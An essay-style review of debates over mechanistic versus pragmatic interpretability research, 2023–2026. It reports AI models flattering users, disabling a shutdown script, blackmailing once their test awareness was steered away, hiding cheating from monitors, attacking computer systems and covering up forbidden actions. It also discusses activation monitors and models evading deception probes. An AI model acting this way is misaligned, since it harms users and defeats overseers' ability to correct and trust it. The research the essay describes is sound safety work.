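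Mosbach and colleagues tested whether the complaint was true, and their citation data mostly contradict it. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences has more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper 57.1% of the time. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the area. In the survey, 60% of respondents who did not work on interpretability said that it gave them research ideas, and only 9 of all 138 respondents said it did not affect their work.

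The answers about progress were less favourable. Most respondents thought that without interpretability, NLP would have advanced more slowly over the previous five years, but its advances would still have been possible. Those who worked on interpretability, read the most about it or used its concepts most often gave its effect lower ratings than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the work better. They may also have judged it by the average paper, while outsiders saw only the famous ones. Opinions also depended on the use. 72% considered interpretability very important for work on bias, while 31% considered it unimportant for engineering large language models.

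Mosbach and colleagues' close reading of influential papers also gave mixed results. They found many new methods that grew out of interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from other areas cited such findings without depending on them. This suggests that interpretability had practical uses, though seldom in the work that changed the field most.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks the complaint is unfair. His examples include the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer, and studies of how models represent word order, which helped make very long inputs possible. But he counts engineers' informal analysis as interpretability, and by that definition almost any improvement that began with looking closely at a model counts as a success for the field. Critics usually mean specialised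 methods such as probes and circuits, for which he lists fewer successes.

Potts is more critical of the field's record in AI safety. In 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery or used one to fix the problem. Potts would have taken such a case as proof that safety and interpretability belonged together. He advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety", improve models in more concrete ways and study things that people care about.

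Dissatisfaction therefore explains the second change of direction much better than the first. Early work on circuits had no better record of practical use than probing did, so researchers who only wanted useful results had little reason to switch to it in 2021. By 2024 the newer community had spent years on its own methods and had begun to complain that they too had little practical use.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

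Nanda, Engels and colleagues published their change of plan on 1 December 2025. They had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but were disappointed by their own and others' progress. The reconstruction error of SAEs showed no sign of disappearing, and backup components made the results of causal experiments harder to interpret. Methods designed to explain one prediction are also poorly suited to new models, which reason at length, use tools and choose their words partly at random.

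They were also optimistic because researchers now have real cases to explain, such as newer models that sometimes cheat or resist shutdown. Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden goal and test whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it.

They recommend that researchers start from a distant aim, which they call a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers cannot work on future models, so they choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in a present-day model whose solution would be evidence of progress towards the aim. They then try the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes, and develop new ones only if those fail.

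The main example Nanda, Engels and colleagues give is from Anthropic, which steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to recognise tests. This raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8%. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. However, several other vectors also stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, yet did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The researchers therefore have to show that the vector they chose revealed what the model would do if it did not recognise the test, and did not itself cause the behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this is a central difficulty.

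Another of their examples needed no access to activations. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems in an environment that would shut down before the model had finished. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation because this simple method had worked.

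A few years earlier, hardly anyone would have called this mechanistic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues agree that their programme is something broader and don't think the name matters. They also no longer believe that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than those that don't. They think rigour comes from trying to prove oneself wrong and combining several kinds of evidence.

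### The defence of full understanding

Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". A few days after the Google DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that such reports were exaggerated. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

Gao gives two reasons to aim for full understanding. First, a model's behaviour often fits several explanations, for example when researchers suspect that it is scheming. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment reveals little and the overall picture may be wrong. Second, future systems will differ from present ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

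Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards "full understanding" well enough, though critics often object that nobody can. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones simulated from its written description, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and check how much worse the model performs. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. That leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but it also shows how far off the goal is.

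Gao's main evidence is his team's work on circuit sparsity, in which they train new models to have few connections. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao reports that about half a dozen channels and neurons in the sparse models explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The test was also somewhat stricter, because the team replaced everything outside the circuit with averages from general text rather than from similar sentences.

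This is a large improvement, but it was shown in models that researchers built to be easy to understand. Gao concedes this limitation and expects the techniques to extend to existing models. He also concedes that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. As the next goal, he proposes a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model.

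One commenter on Gao's post questioned whether "full understanding" makes sense as a goal, because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about the model with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that might change the answer. If "full understanding" means an answer that is more reliable than other methods can give, the commenter saw little difference from the pragmatic approach.

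Another commenter gave a better argument for ambition. If developers keep adjusting a model until a probe stops finding deception, the model may still deceive in ways the probe can't detect, much as OpenAI's penalty on written reasoning hid a model's cheating from the monitor. Someone who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly, and might also be harder to fool. The argument depends on researchers reaching that understanding in time, and the Google DeepMind team doubts they will.

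The pragmatic approach was still a minority position when these exchanges took place. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that it occupied the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, while Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for that older programme. These are rough guesses, and at least one researcher is listed under both approaches. The reverse-engineering list also includes Belinkov and Bau, so it is not limited to people who came to the subject through AI safety.

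In late 2026, Goodfire's work on neurons gave the ambitious side new evidence. Cammarata now thinks the prospects for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared, and he reports similar results in models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. But Tigges and colleagues took their detailed measurements on a much smaller model, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

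### When the score replaces the goal

Other critics of the pragmatic turn worry about its effect on research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work and must still get better results than people who just prompt the model. In its view, work survives if it beats simpler methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The post cites natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into English, as an example that satisfies neither pragmatists nor their critics. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect.

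Nanda, Engels and colleagues had partly answered this by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Examples include finding a hidden goal that another team has planted in a model, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. They also accept research driven by curiosity, but want researchers to set a time limit on it, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective check on their findings.

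Nanda, Engels and colleagues also describe how Lindsey's team at Anthropic works differently, usually beginning with a question and exploring freely, and leaving objective tests until the end. Lu's project, for example, began by asking what "the Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is. After a month or two without a clear goal, the team found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. The team asked only afterwards whether holding the model to a high value along that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that a fixed task might have prevented this discovery. They think such freedom suits a team with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, but not most of their readers.

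A commenter on their post applied the same objection to science more broadly, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had only considered plans likely to produce results within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that open-ended curiosity had also helped to create dangerous AI. Historical examples can't settle this disagreement, because we remember the curious people who turned out to be right.

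*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that mostly supports the pragmatic approach, raises a more practical objection. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that researchers can improve their score on a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal, for example by building a lie detector that only notices when a model writes something like "I should lie now". They advise people to look for such faults in their own work, but the reviewer points out that they don't explain who should do this, when, or how.

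Research on lie detection gives an example of this danger. Detectors had scored well for over a year on lies that models were instructed to tell before Cooney and colleagues, at another organisation, showed that the detectors did much worse on lies that models were trained to tell. This supports the reviewer's concern about who does the checking, because a team that has spent months improving a score has little incentive to build a test that would lower it.

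### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had made a similar change over the previous year. The team had mainly aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how these work together. It now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a much shorter horizon than the ten years that Nanda, Engels and colleagues allow.

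One reason is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to, so the team wants to monitor activations for problems that never appear in the text. Another is that there is more misconduct to explain. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. After such an incident, a company has to find out what the model was responding to and explain the cause in terms the public can follow. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, because attempts to shape Claude's character have often worked only in narrow contexts.

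Lindsey still lists basic research on how models think and generalise among the team's aims, but expects to describe this at several levels, not only in terms of small components. Translating activations into text has gone better than explaining mechanisms completely, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

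Anthropic has thus committed itself further to AI safety, the area where Potts had seen the least success. He had advised the field to diversify its goals. Since Potts wrote, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used an NLA to trace Claude Opus 4.6's stray answers in Russian to faulty training examples. This is close to the kind of success he had found lacking with GPT-4o, though the problem was minor and Anthropic had built both the model and the tool.
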